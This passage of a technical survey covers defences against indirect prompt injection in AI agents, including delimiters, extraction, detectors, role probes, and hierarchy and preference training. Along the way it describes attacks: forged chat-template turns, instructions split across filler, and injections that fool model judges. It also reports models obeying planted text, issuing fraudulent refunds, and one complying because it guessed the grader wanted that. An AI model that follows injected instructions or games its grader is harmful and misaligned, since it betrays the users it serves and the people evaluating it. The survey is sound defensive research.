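The next step up in effort is to visibly mark tool output and tell the model, in the system text, not to obey anything marked. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to do this. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Data marking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole passage. Encoding converts the text to a scheme such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

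Microsoft researchers used 1,000 synthetic documents that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised these documents without a defence, the attack worked more than half the time. A warning alone made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the attack's success rate, data marking cut it to 3.1 per cent and encoding cut it to zero. Data marking did not harm performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo perform much worse, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

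Those models date from 2023, and every document carried a variation on one simple attack. Later tests of delimiters have been much less encouraging. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tested them against the strongest of three standard AgentDojo attacks. Delimiters lowered the attack's success rate from 26.5 to 23.3 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, from 22.2 to 13.2 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 29.8 to 25.1 for Qwen3-32B.

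*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports that, on banking tasks with three models, the attack success rate fell from 18.1 to 17.4 per cent with delimiters around tool output. When the injection was in a tool's description, which lies outside the delimiters, the rate rose from 51.1 to 53.9 per cent. *AgentShield* (2026) reports that delimiters helped on only one of four models, and that the rate rose by 3.3 points on GPT-4o-mini.

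Delimiters can also have side effects. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that they made small models more likely to write several tool-call blocks in a row, which the harness could not parse. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), marking untrusted text lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 48 to 40 per cent, but episodes in the two most severe categories rose from one to three. These are too few to show that the defence made severe outcomes more likely, but they are a reason to check how severe the remaining attacks are.

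Most of these tests used delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the results are weak evidence about data marking. Google tested something closer to data marking by inserting a special token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that this works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. That can help, but it doesn't mean the model has learned to track who wrote the text, and it may help less against an injection with no obvious trigger phrase.

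A marked passage can also mislead the model without giving it a command. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), a model assigned customer-support tickets to teams, and an attacker added one line naming the wrong team as the correct one. This cut the model's accuracy from 87 to 33 per cent. The attack succeeded on 23 per cent of tickets when the prompt included a warning, 12 per cent when it marked the message as untrusted, and 11 per cent when it put the claim in a separate field labelled as unverified. But when the attacker could try 100 versions of the line, at least one succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of tickets, whether the prompt used the warning or the separate field.

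### Why a label in the text can be forged

Delimiters are tokens in the same sequence as the text they enclose. The harness can identify the delimiters it added, but the model receives only the finished sequence. If the supplier's page contains the closing delimiter followed by what looks like an employee's request, the model has to infer which boundary is real.

The harness can make such forgeries harder by stripping the symbol from tool output before adding its own, or by generating a new random separator for each request, as *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) proposes. Someone who wrote the page last week can't have included a separator generated today. The separator has to change every time because an attacker may persuade the model to reveal one and then reuse it.

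Attackers can also forge structured data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes forged JSON fields and fake web buttons with the same identifier as a real one. One defence it tests adds a random six-character suffix to every genuine field name and tells the model to trust only those fields. A suffix of lower-case letters and digits has more than two billion possible values. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) goes further and gives each segment of the prompt a cryptographic signature, which nobody can forge without the private key.

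Random strings and signatures establish where untrusted text begins and ends, but they don't stop the model from following an instruction inside that text. *LTBD* (2026), which trains a model to recognise special delimiters, reports that forging them gave attackers almost no advantage over a plain injection. The remaining risk with such delimiters comes from instructions in the text they enclose.

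The forgery doesn't have to be exact, either. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) formatted injections as complete turns in the target model's own template. Across six open models, this raised the average attack success rate from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent on AgentDojo and from 15.13 to 45.90 per cent on InjecAgent. A longer version contained an invented seven-turn conversation in which the user explains why an extra action is needed and the assistant agrees. It reached 52.33 per cent on InjecAgent.

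Chang and colleagues did not know the chat templates of three closed models, so they used templates from open models in their injections. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 6.4 per cent with a plain injection to 40.1 per cent with one that used the template of gpt-oss, an open model from the same company. When they randomly changed a tenth of the template's characters, the injections still succeeded more often than plain ones on all three models tested. A filter that deletes only exact copies of the template's markers would therefore miss these altered versions.

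In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, reported a larger but less formal test of forged tags. He made just over 5,000 attempts on 42 models in three days. In most of them, the tool result was a weather report that also told the model to output a code word. Claude Opus 5 never complied with the plain command, but complied in all six trials when the same text came as a real user message. Generic forged tags produced compliance in 33 per cent of trials, and forged tags in the style of Llama 3 did so in 83 per cent. The same wording without tags produced no compliance.

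Model size did not predict resistance. A model with 675 billion parameters failed 80 of 90 trials, while one with 4 billion passed all 90. What the attacker asked for mattered more. A calmly worded request, without forged tags, to replace the whole answer with the code word succeeded in 34.4 per cent of trials, and an aggressive version in 38.5 per cent. A calm request to add the code word to the normal answer succeeded in 88.5 per cent. When Fisher gave 16 models a refund tool, 12 of them made fraudulent refunds, 34 in total across 144 trials.

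These figures need confirming with more careful tests. Each model had only six trials per condition, so a model that refused all six times could still have a true compliance rate of nearly 40 per cent. Fisher found four scoring and design errors, which he corrected by rescoring saved responses. The code word also made it obvious that this was a test. One model identified the injection in its reasoning but complied because it inferred that the grader wanted it to. However, the comparison with and without tags agrees with Chang and colleagues' results, and with the earlier finding by Ye and colleagues that models can treat text as having a role it was never given.

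### Wrapping untrusted text in a mock tool call

Model developers train their models to give tool results the least authority, so a developer might try to use the tool role to label untrusted text. The software invents a tool call and supplies the text as its result. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, a study presented at a 2026 workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, tested this on seven models that were judging other models' answers.

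The three tasks were marking a maths answer right or wrong, scoring a reply, and choosing the better of two replies. For each task, an automated search looked for text that would get a favourable verdict whatever the question. Wrapping the answer in a mock tool call did not broadly improve resistance to these attacks. On the maths task, it usually made them more successful, the opposite of what the ranking of roles would predict. Results on the other two tasks were mixed and depended on the model.

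One possible reason is that tool results are usually accurate in training, since search results and program output tend to be more accurate than the model's memory. A model may therefore be unlikely to follow commands in a tool result but likely to accept its factual claims, and a judge that accepts a false claim about an answer will mark it wrongly. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls* also includes a version with a warning in the tool description that the content was untrusted and might contain an injection, but the warnings did not help consistently.

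The study shows that moving text into the tool role does not reliably make a model distrust that text. The judges it tested only give verdicts, so the study doesn't show that agents should stop using the tool role for real tool results.

### Keeping only the fields a task needs

A filter can avoid the problem with labels by withholding text from the model. The invoice agent needs the supplier's payment terms, which might be just a number of days. If the harness extracts that number and discards the rest of the page, a hidden paragraph about a new bank account never enters the context window.

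Yu and colleagues built a general version of this idea. When the agent calls a tool, a language model writes down what data it expects, what format the data should have and what values would make sense. It then extracts only matching data from the result. Some tasks need long passages, such as the body of an email, so a further check tests whether the model tries to call a tool when given the text. If it does, the model removes the part that prompted the call.

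The table shows their results for gpt-oss-120b. Attack success is for the strongest attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 26.5% |
| Delimiters | 70.1% | 23.3% |
| Detector that discards flagged results | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| Extract needed fields | 54.6% | 4.5% |
| Remove text that prompts tool calls | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Extract fields, then remove such text | 48.5% | 0.5% |

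The combined method nearly eliminated these attacks but also made the agent less useful. The loss was greater for Qwen3-32B, which went from completing 83.5 per cent of ordinary tasks to 45.4 per cent. With extraction alone, that model completed 63.9 per cent, or 72.2 per cent when the extracting model could also read the whole conversation. Yu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the check for tool calls, which sometimes removed information the task needed.

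The extracting model also reads the attacker's text, and the tests did not include an attack designed to fool it. Where the data has a fixed format, ordinary code can extract it without that risk. For example, a program that accepts only a whole number between 0 and 120 as the payment period can't pass on a sentence.

But even a strict format can admit a false value. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a doctor's email address to send a payment and finds an attacker's address where the doctor's should be. The method doesn't stop this attack, because the agent calls only tools that the user's task requires. It also doesn't protect the invoice agent if its harness treats an account number on the supplier's page as a needed field.

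### Removing instruction-like text

If a task needs free text, a filter can try to delete only the injection. *PISanitizer* (2025) sets three goals for such a filter: remove the injected text, run quickly, and leave the rest useful for the task. The last goal is difficult because legitimate documents often contain instructions.

*VIGIL* (2026) uses a broad filter for tool descriptions. It deletes any sentence that contains an imperative, a recommendation or a word such as "must" or "should", except in parameter documentation. On a supplier's page, the same rules would delete "Invoices must be paid within 30 days", which is the information the invoice agent was looking for.

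*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses narrower rules and no model. It removes forged role headers and turns, text that addresses the agent about its task, and dictated tool calls. It also removes any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. That rule would catch the passage on the supplier's page if its wording matched, but it would also remove a genuine notice. Another rule looks for the exact tags that a benchmark puts around its injections, so a good score on that benchmark would overstate how well the filter handles unfamiliar attacks.

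Another option is to train a model to copy its input and leave out any injection. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that early versions sometimes deleted an injection and then made up a continuation instead of copying the remaining text. A harness that uses a filter like this should compare the filter's output with the original and reject any added words.

Deleting whole paragraphs avoids invented text but is less precise. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), a classifier that removed suspicious segments kept 93 per cent of the text, and the models still complied with injections 22 per cent of the time, averaged over 17 types. No filter of this kind can recognise a plain statement as an attack if its only flaw is that it is false.

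### Detectors and the base rate

A detector scores each passage of tool output and flags any that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless passages, and one passage in 10,000 contains an attack. In a million passages, it would catch about 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless passages.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
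|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

There are 10,094 alarms, and 95 of them are real, or 0.94 per cent. The general formula is

P(attack | alarm) = d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of passages that contain an attack. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.0095 per cent, or one harmless passage in 10,500.

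Attacks may be rarer still. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks among 142.7 million GitHub posts, or about one in 3.3 million. At that rate, the same detector would raise roughly 35,000 alarms for each real attack. An agent that strangers deliberately target would receive attacks at a much higher rate, so a developer should estimate the rate for the agent's own sources.

The effect on users depends on what the harness does after an alarm. If it stops the task, and the agent reads 50 harmless passages per task, false alarms will stop about 39 per cent of tasks, assuming the errors are independent. If it only records the alarm or asks for confirmation before a payment, the same false alarms are much less disruptive. The detector is still informative, because a passage it clears has only about a one in 198,000 chance of containing an attack, compared with one in 10,000 before the check.

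Real detectors often fall short of the 95 per cent in this example. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of them on tool outputs from agents. The attacks came from AgentDojo; τ-bench, which simulates customer service; and BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code. The last three columns show the share of injections caught when the threshold allows 1 per cent false alarms.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default setting | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
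|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard had clearly the best results on BIPIA, but on AgentDojo its default setting would have stopped 59.8 per cent of harmless tasks, including one in which a tool had only confirmed a password change. Its training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks used in this test. It had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1 per cent of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8 per cent of the others. A detector seems to need training on text in the same form as the text it will check.

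Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless outputs as in the test, which favours the detectors, and all the attacks were fixed in advance. Detection rates would be lower against an attacker who knows the detector. False-alarm rates are more dependable, because they don't involve an attacker and were similar on the two agent benchmarks. But they depend on format. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent.

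A detector's errors can also depend on the language of the text. In AgentShield's tests, a widely used ProtectAI detector flagged 97.5 per cent of harmless Kurdish text and 75 per cent of harmless Arabic text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector with acceptable overall accuracy may still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable. A developer can measure this risk before launch by running candidate detectors on a few thousand of the agent's own harmless tool results and counting how many tasks each would interrupt.

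### Instructions split into fragments

A detector that checks one passage at a time relies on the passage containing a recognisable attack. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested attacks that contained no complete malicious instruction. They split each instruction into two fragments under a shared label, placed the fragments in long filler text, and added a cue telling the agent to find the labelled fragments, combine them and act on the result. The cue did not mention the harmful action, its target or the tool.

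An automated search then revised the fragments and the cue based on the agent's responses, with up to 129 runs for each attack. Across seven models with email, GitHub and Slack tools, the average success rate was 61.4 per cent with 8,000 tokens of filler. A similar search that kept the instruction in one piece reached 32.8 per cent, and fragments without a search reached 5.1 per cent.

On the four models that Lee and colleagues studied most closely, optimised fragments succeeded in 75.3 per cent of cases with filler and in none without it. The attack's success rate was only 8.6 per cent on GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the test.

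The attack also worked when the fragments were in different tool outputs, with an average success rate of 40.7 per cent with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6 per cent with 16,000. In this version, each fragment appeared three times and an opening note encouraged the agent to remember related information. GPT-5.6-Luna never complied, while success on the other models ranged from 3.7 per cent on Qwen-3.6-27B to 96.3 per cent on Ministral-3-14B with the longer filler.

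Lee and colleagues left tests against stronger defences for later work, so their rates don't show how many fragmented attacks would get past a filter. A detector that reads each output separately can't find an instruction split across two of them, though it might still flag the cue, which is an instruction addressed to the agent. Checking the accumulated context would give the detector all the pieces, but many detectors read only 512 tokens at a time. Strict extraction is better suited to these attacks because a field that accepts only a number of days can't hold a fragment or a cue.

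The measures therefore have different gaps.

| Measure | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping reserved tokens | Forged turns that use the exact markers | Similar-looking markers, and injections without markers |
| Delimiters or data marking | Some fixed injections | Persuasive text inside a genuine boundary |
| Extracting fields | Commands and fragments outside the permitted format | A false value in a permitted field |
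| Removing instructions | Commands that match its rules or training | False facts, and commands in unfamiliar wording |
| Detecting attacks in each output | Attacks similar to its training data | Unfamiliar formats, and instructions split across outputs |

### Whether to use imperfect filters

Simple filters are worth having because many real attacks are crude. Stripping HTML comments was enough to stop all 43 of the GitHub attacks. Stripping comments and escaping role tokens both take little computation and rarely remove anything an agent needs.

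Filtering also helps when other software already blocks dangerous actions. *SPILLWAY* points out that a model which has read an injection may keep working for the attacker and neglect the user's task, even if every harmful call fails. For example, an invoice agent might keep trying to pay a blocked account, losing no money but leaving the supplier unpaid.

One argument against relying on filters is that attackers can try repeatedly. If a filter stops 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can send 100 different emails has a 99.4 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Attempts are rarely independent, but the ticket-routing tests came close to this result, and adaptive attacks have defeated many other published defences. A low average attack success rate can also tempt a company to give its agent more access, so an attack that gets through causes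 more damage.

For the invoice agent, the harness can escape role tokens, drop hidden parts of the supplier's page and pass on only the payment period. It can also log a detector's alarms for later investigation without stopping payments. The account number on the invoice is harder to protect, because the agent needs that field and a forged number looks like a real one. The company has to check the number against a record that the invoice's sender can't edit.

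## Testing and training a model to keep instructions and data apart

A filter has to catch the planted passage before the model reads it. If the model used tool output only as information, not as instructions, a passage that got through would do much less harm. Researchers have tried to train or build this separation into models, and have studied the models' internals to find out why it fails.

### Measuring role confusion

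Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for the failure in which text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. They measure it with classifiers they call role probes, which recover a role tag from a model's internal activations. Each linear probe takes weighted sums of the activations at a token and converts them into a probability for each role.

The researchers trained the probes on identical web text under every tag because a probe trained on real conversations could score well by learning the style of each kind of turn. User turns tend to contain questions, and reasoning turns tend to contain plans.

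But in the gardening conversation, the probe's reading for the model's reasoning stayed at about 85 per cent whether the tags were correct, missing or wrong. Although the probe had learned only the effect of tags, it was responding to style, so style and tags must shift the activations in much the same direction.

An agent faces a slightly different mismatch, where text that sounds like a user arrives in a tool result. Ye and colleagues tested this in four open models, using 200 real conversations. When the users' text was in user tags, its average "user" probability was between 84 and almost 100 per cent. When the same text was in tool tags, that probability was still between 76 and 88 per cent, and the "tool" probability never exceeded 20 per cent.

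An attacker can also claim a role outright. The researchers wrote 212 introductions to the same command, which told an agent to upload a file of secrets. When they ranked the introductions by the command's "user" probability, the top 5 per cent all attributed the command to the user, though only 24 per cent of the full set did. The researchers drew on these introductions for the 1,000 agent attacks in which success rose with measured confusion, from 2 to 70 per cent. The trend also held among only the introductions that attributed the command to the user, so the probe was measuring more than the presence of that claim.

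The rewording test supports the same conclusion. Changing the style of the forged reasoning cut its success rate from 61 to 10 per cent and its average "reasoning" probability from 79 to 29 per cent. But that test used chat requests, so the 1,000 agent attempts are better evidence about tools.

Role confusion can happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and, in later turns, treats it as one. An agent that does this can produce its own approval for a payment.

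### Reading the role signal and changing it

A probe can predict which attacks succeed without identifying why they succeed. The wording that raises the "user" probability might also make the command more persuasive in some other way. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the activations directly and kept the text the same.

The researchers define a text's role, as instruction or data, by the task rather than the tag. The words "Calculate 24 plus 76" are an instruction if the user asks the model to carry them out, and data if the user asks for a summary of a note that contains them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a classifier told the two apart with a score of 0.924, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did so even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training. A classifier given only features such as length, position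 and punctuation scored 0.508.

The researchers then used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They paired 100 requests for the weather with 100 requests for a calculation, and copied only the part of the state along the role direction. This direction is the difference between the average instruction state and the average data state. At layers 8 to 16, where the role was readable, copying this part never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82 to 98 per cent of pairs, while copying the rest of the state changed it in 4 to 7 per cent.

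Both prompts in each pair were genuine requests, so they differed in the tool they needed, not in their role. The test shows that later layers are sensitive to changes along the role direction, but not that the model normally uses that direction to decide whose instructions to follow.

The role direction separated AgentDojo runs in which the attack succeeded from runs in which it failed, with a score of 0.835 at layer 24. But when Yu and colleagues reduced the signal along that direction during attacks on simulated Slack tasks, the success rate stayed near its original 34.6 per cent. Reducing the signal along a different direction, calculated from successful and failed attacks on the same kind of task, lowered the rate to 21.2 per cent. The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate fell from 32.5 per cent to 31.6 with the role direction and to 19.5 with the task-specific one.

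In a simpler test, editing along the role direction cut attack success from 46 to 26 per cent. Directions that worked in one setting transferred poorly to others. One calculated from tool outputs cut attack success in that setting from 85.2 to 15.4 per cent but had little effect on attacks through Slack or stored memory. On Llama, a fixed direction gave no protection against adaptive attacks.

Together, the two studies support using a role probe as a diagnostic tool. A developer can use one to find tool results that a model represents as user text, or to compare ways of formatting a page. A better probe reading is not evidence that the agent is safer until a behavioural test confirms it. The second study used smaller models and a different definition of role, so it does not refute the first. Neither study shows that correcting the role signal alone would stop an attack.

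A model can also recognise which instruction takes priority and still disobey it. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) read the reasoning of three models and sorted their failures by the first step that went wrong: finding the relevant instructions, ranking them, or carrying out the decision. In one case, a model noted that it must not reveal an access code, then wrote out its instructions as pseudocode that included the access code.

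Where the models usually failed depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures usually came from ranking the rules wrongly when the conflicting messages were close together, but increasingly from missing the higher-ranking message when other turns separated them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks mostly came at the last step.

In another test, the system text told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. Compliance fell from 61.7 per cent when one unrelated turn separated the two instructions to zero when eight did. When asked to look for a conflict, the model could still identify it almost perfectly. Training therefore has to do more than teach a model to recognise who is speaking.

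### Training on an order of authority

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the first training-based remedy in 2024. They defined three levels of authority for system, user and tool messages, and wrote synthetic examples of conflicts between the levels. They trained GPT-3.5 on these examples with supervised learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

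Later work replaced human feedback with automatic checks of the model's answers. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) adapts an existing set of instruction-following tasks so that the system and user messages sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. The model is prompted to reason about how the two messages relate before it answers, and a program scores the result.

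OpenAI's successor, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), adds an attacker. The paper begins with a rule for resolving conflicts between instructions. The rule starts with every possible response and goes down the ranking from system to developer, user and tool. At each level, it keeps only the responses that satisfy the new instruction, unless that would leave none, in which case it ignores the instruction.

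The training tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between higher-ranking and lower-ranking messages. A higher-ranking message might require valid JSON or forbid the model to reveal a PIN, and a short program checks whether the response complies. A second model, without safety training, writes a lower-ranking message designed to make the defending model break that instruction, tries it and revises it using the program's feedback. The defending model then receives a reward for each response that passes the check. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist because it has to beat a defending model that keeps improving.

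The table shows results for GPT-5-Mini.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Injections resisted, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Attacks resisted, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
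| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human result is the most informative about security, because the 127 paid attackers could revise their attempts and earned a bounty for succeeding. They made an average of 52 attempts on each task against the trained model. The internal injection test used fixed attacks, so its perfect score is less informative. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and rose as training continued.

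The main drawback was that people's preferences shifted away from the trained model in ordinary conversation. Refusals could have been a larger problem if the researchers had not included tasks that only look forbidden, such as repeating a password that the system text says is not confidential. Without these tasks, average robustness rose slightly to 95.7 per cent, but the helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

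Ranking instructions by authority doesn't fully protect agents, because the model still follows a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with everything above it. The employee never told the invoice agent not to send a copy of the invoice to a third party, so an instruction on a web page to send one doesn't contradict any explicit instruction. Kariyappa and Suh address this by treating any action outside the scope of the user's request as a conflict. The model then has to judge that scope, which is harder than spotting two contradictory instructions.

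### Preference training against injections

Other researchers use a stricter rule and train models to ignore every instruction in the data, whether or not it conflicts with anything. Sizhe Chen and colleagues developed two early versions, StruQ and SecAlign. Both put special delimiters around untrusted text and remove reserved tokens from it. According to *May I have your Attention* (2025), StruQ trains directly on examples of attacks, while SecAlign trains the model to prefer one response over another.

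*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes the improved recipe that most later work uses for comparison:

1. Take a task with some accompanying data, such as a question about a paragraph.
2. Insert a second, unrelated task at the beginning or end of the data, as an injection.
3. Have the original model answer the first task without the injection. This is the preferred response.
4. Have it answer the second task on its own. This is the rejected response.
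5. Train the model to favour the preferred response when it receives the data with the injection.

Varying the injection's position keeps the model from learning to ignore one part of the data. Using the model's own responses avoids teaching it an unrelated change of style. The trained model takes no longer to run than the original.

Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

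loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(w | x) / p₀(w | x) ) − log( p(l | x) / p₀(l | x) ) ] )

Here x is the input with the injection, w is the preferred response, and l is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns the probabilities p, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns p₀. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the comparison.

This recipe stops almost all simple attacks. *Learning to Inject* (2026) found that attacks built from fixed templates had success rates at or near 0 per cent against Meta-SecAlign-70B, but attacks found by reinforcement learning still got through. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) attribute this weakness to training only on weak attacks and to a loss that compares the model with the original model, which is itself vulnerable.

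To illustrate the second problem with invented numbers, suppose that, with an injection present, the original model is 100 times as likely to give the rejected response as the preferred one. Training then makes the two equally likely, so the bracket in the formula is log 100, or about 4.6. This clear improvement lowers the loss and reduces the pressure to improve further, although the model still follows the injection half the time.

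SecPO (secure preference optimisation) changes only the frozen copy's input, removing the injection before computing p₀. On that clean input, the copy might favour the preferred response by 1,000 to 1. For the same half-trained model, the bracket then becomes −log 1,000, or about −6.9. At the β of 0.1 that the researchers used, training pushes the model towards the preferred response about 1.7 times as strongly as under DPO. Using the copy's behaviour on clean inputs as a target also preserves the model's ordinary usefulness.

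The researchers strengthened the training attacks too. For each example, one model proposed eight injections in each of 30 rounds, and a second model scored how far each had succeeded. The best of the 240 attempts became the training input. Generating these attacks for the small Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The researchers reused them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

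The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B on instruction-following tasks. The first two attacks had up to 800 attempts per task and the third had 10. The last column averages six tests of ordinary ability.

| Training | Genetic search | Tree search | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 88.4% |
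| Stronger attacks, DPO loss | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% | 88.5% |
| Stronger attacks, SecPO loss | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 89.1% |

On AgentDojo, genetic search with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 81.3 per cent of tasks with the original model, 78.8 per cent with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8 per cent (seven of 80) with SecPO. Every AgentDojo run also used a simple prompting defence that repeats the user's request, so the results are not due to the model alone. Without an attack, the SecPO model completed 90.7 per cent of tasks and the original completed 89.7 per cent.

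Chen and colleagues switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-27B for these tests, but most agents use reasoning models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests SecAlign, an older recipe not designed for reasoning models, on one such model, Qwen3-8B. The success rates of three sets of fixed attacks fell only from 45.6 to 21.1 per cent, 63.6 to 56.5 and 72.0 to 49.9, and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test dropped from 80.4 to 75.6 per cent. SecOPD, a newer recipe for reasoning models, did much better with the stronger training attacks from Chen and colleagues. On DTaP-Bench, a large set of agent tasks, attack success fell from 48.4 per cent with SecOPD's original training set to 15.5 per cent with theirs.

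### Marking the source inside the network

With all these methods, the model still has to infer from tokens which text is data. Another approach changes the network so that every token carries a mark of its source. The harness has to supply the mark, but an attacker can't forge it by writing different words.

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) marks a token's role by adding a second list to its embedding, and the model learns one such list for each role. In the 2026 paper on gravity-weighted training, ISE mainly changed how readily a model refused, not how accurately it resolved conflicts.

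*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a), a rotation of 90 degrees. The same token then has one representation as an instruction and another as data. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to learn what it means.

That training used about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples and no attacks, so any gain in security came from the architecture. The researchers measured separation by placing an extra instruction in either the instruction section or the data section. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction in the instruction section but not in the data section. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model, with little change in usefulness for most models. It also cut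 the average attack success rate across models from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on text tasks from the BIPIA benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on a StruQ test. ISE made little or no difference.

These tests were single-turn, and ASIDE did badly when Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted it for an agent in *Heads of Security*. With ASIDE, gpt-oss-20b largely lost the ability to call tools. It completed 10 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and almost none in three other agent benchmarks. Careless implementation is an unlikely explanation, because three of ASIDE's developers also worked on *Heads of Security* and the team tried several ways of adapting it.

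Their alternative acts on attention. A transformer layer contains many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over earlier tokens. *Heads of Security* gives each head a small table of gates, and the weight on token j becomes

a(i, j) proportional to σ(g) · exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d)

where g depends on the head and on whether each of the two tokens is trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. If a head would give equal weight to the employee's request and the planted passage, gates of 1.0 and 0.1 change the split from 50:50 to about 91:9. Other heads can keep their access to the page, so the model can still read the payment terms.

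Training adjusts only the gates, using SecAlign's preference pairs, and leaves the model's original weights fixed. The table compares three versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The attack rates are for the most successful of several attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Original | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | none | 349 million | 46,080 |
| Attack success on InjecAgent | 99% | 82% | 1% |
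| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Ordinary AgentDyn tasks completed | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| School maths problems, one worked example | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| MMLU-Pro questions, five worked examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

The last two rows show a weakness in SecAlign that doesn't appear in tests without worked examples. When the prompt contained examples before the real question, the model often answered one of the examples instead. It also handled conversations with several separate requests poorly, and in one case kept returning to a Pad Thai recipe after the user had changed the subject. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from its single-turn training data, and that the gates have too few parameters to learn the same one. More varied data might fix this weakness. A developer who adopts such a model should test it with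 the conversation format the agent will use.

On AgentDyn, where tasks often require an agent to change its plan after reading tool output, the gated Llama completed little more than half as many tasks as the original. SecPO left its model's AgentDyn score unchanged at 71.7 per cent. Gates can also make a model less likely to warn of injections. When asked to summarise emails and flag injections, gpt-oss-20b flagged 11.0 per cent of the injections without gates and 3.1 per cent with them.

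An attacker with access to the model's weights could still defeat the gates. On gpt-oss-20b, reaching a 50 per cent success rate took roughly three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model.

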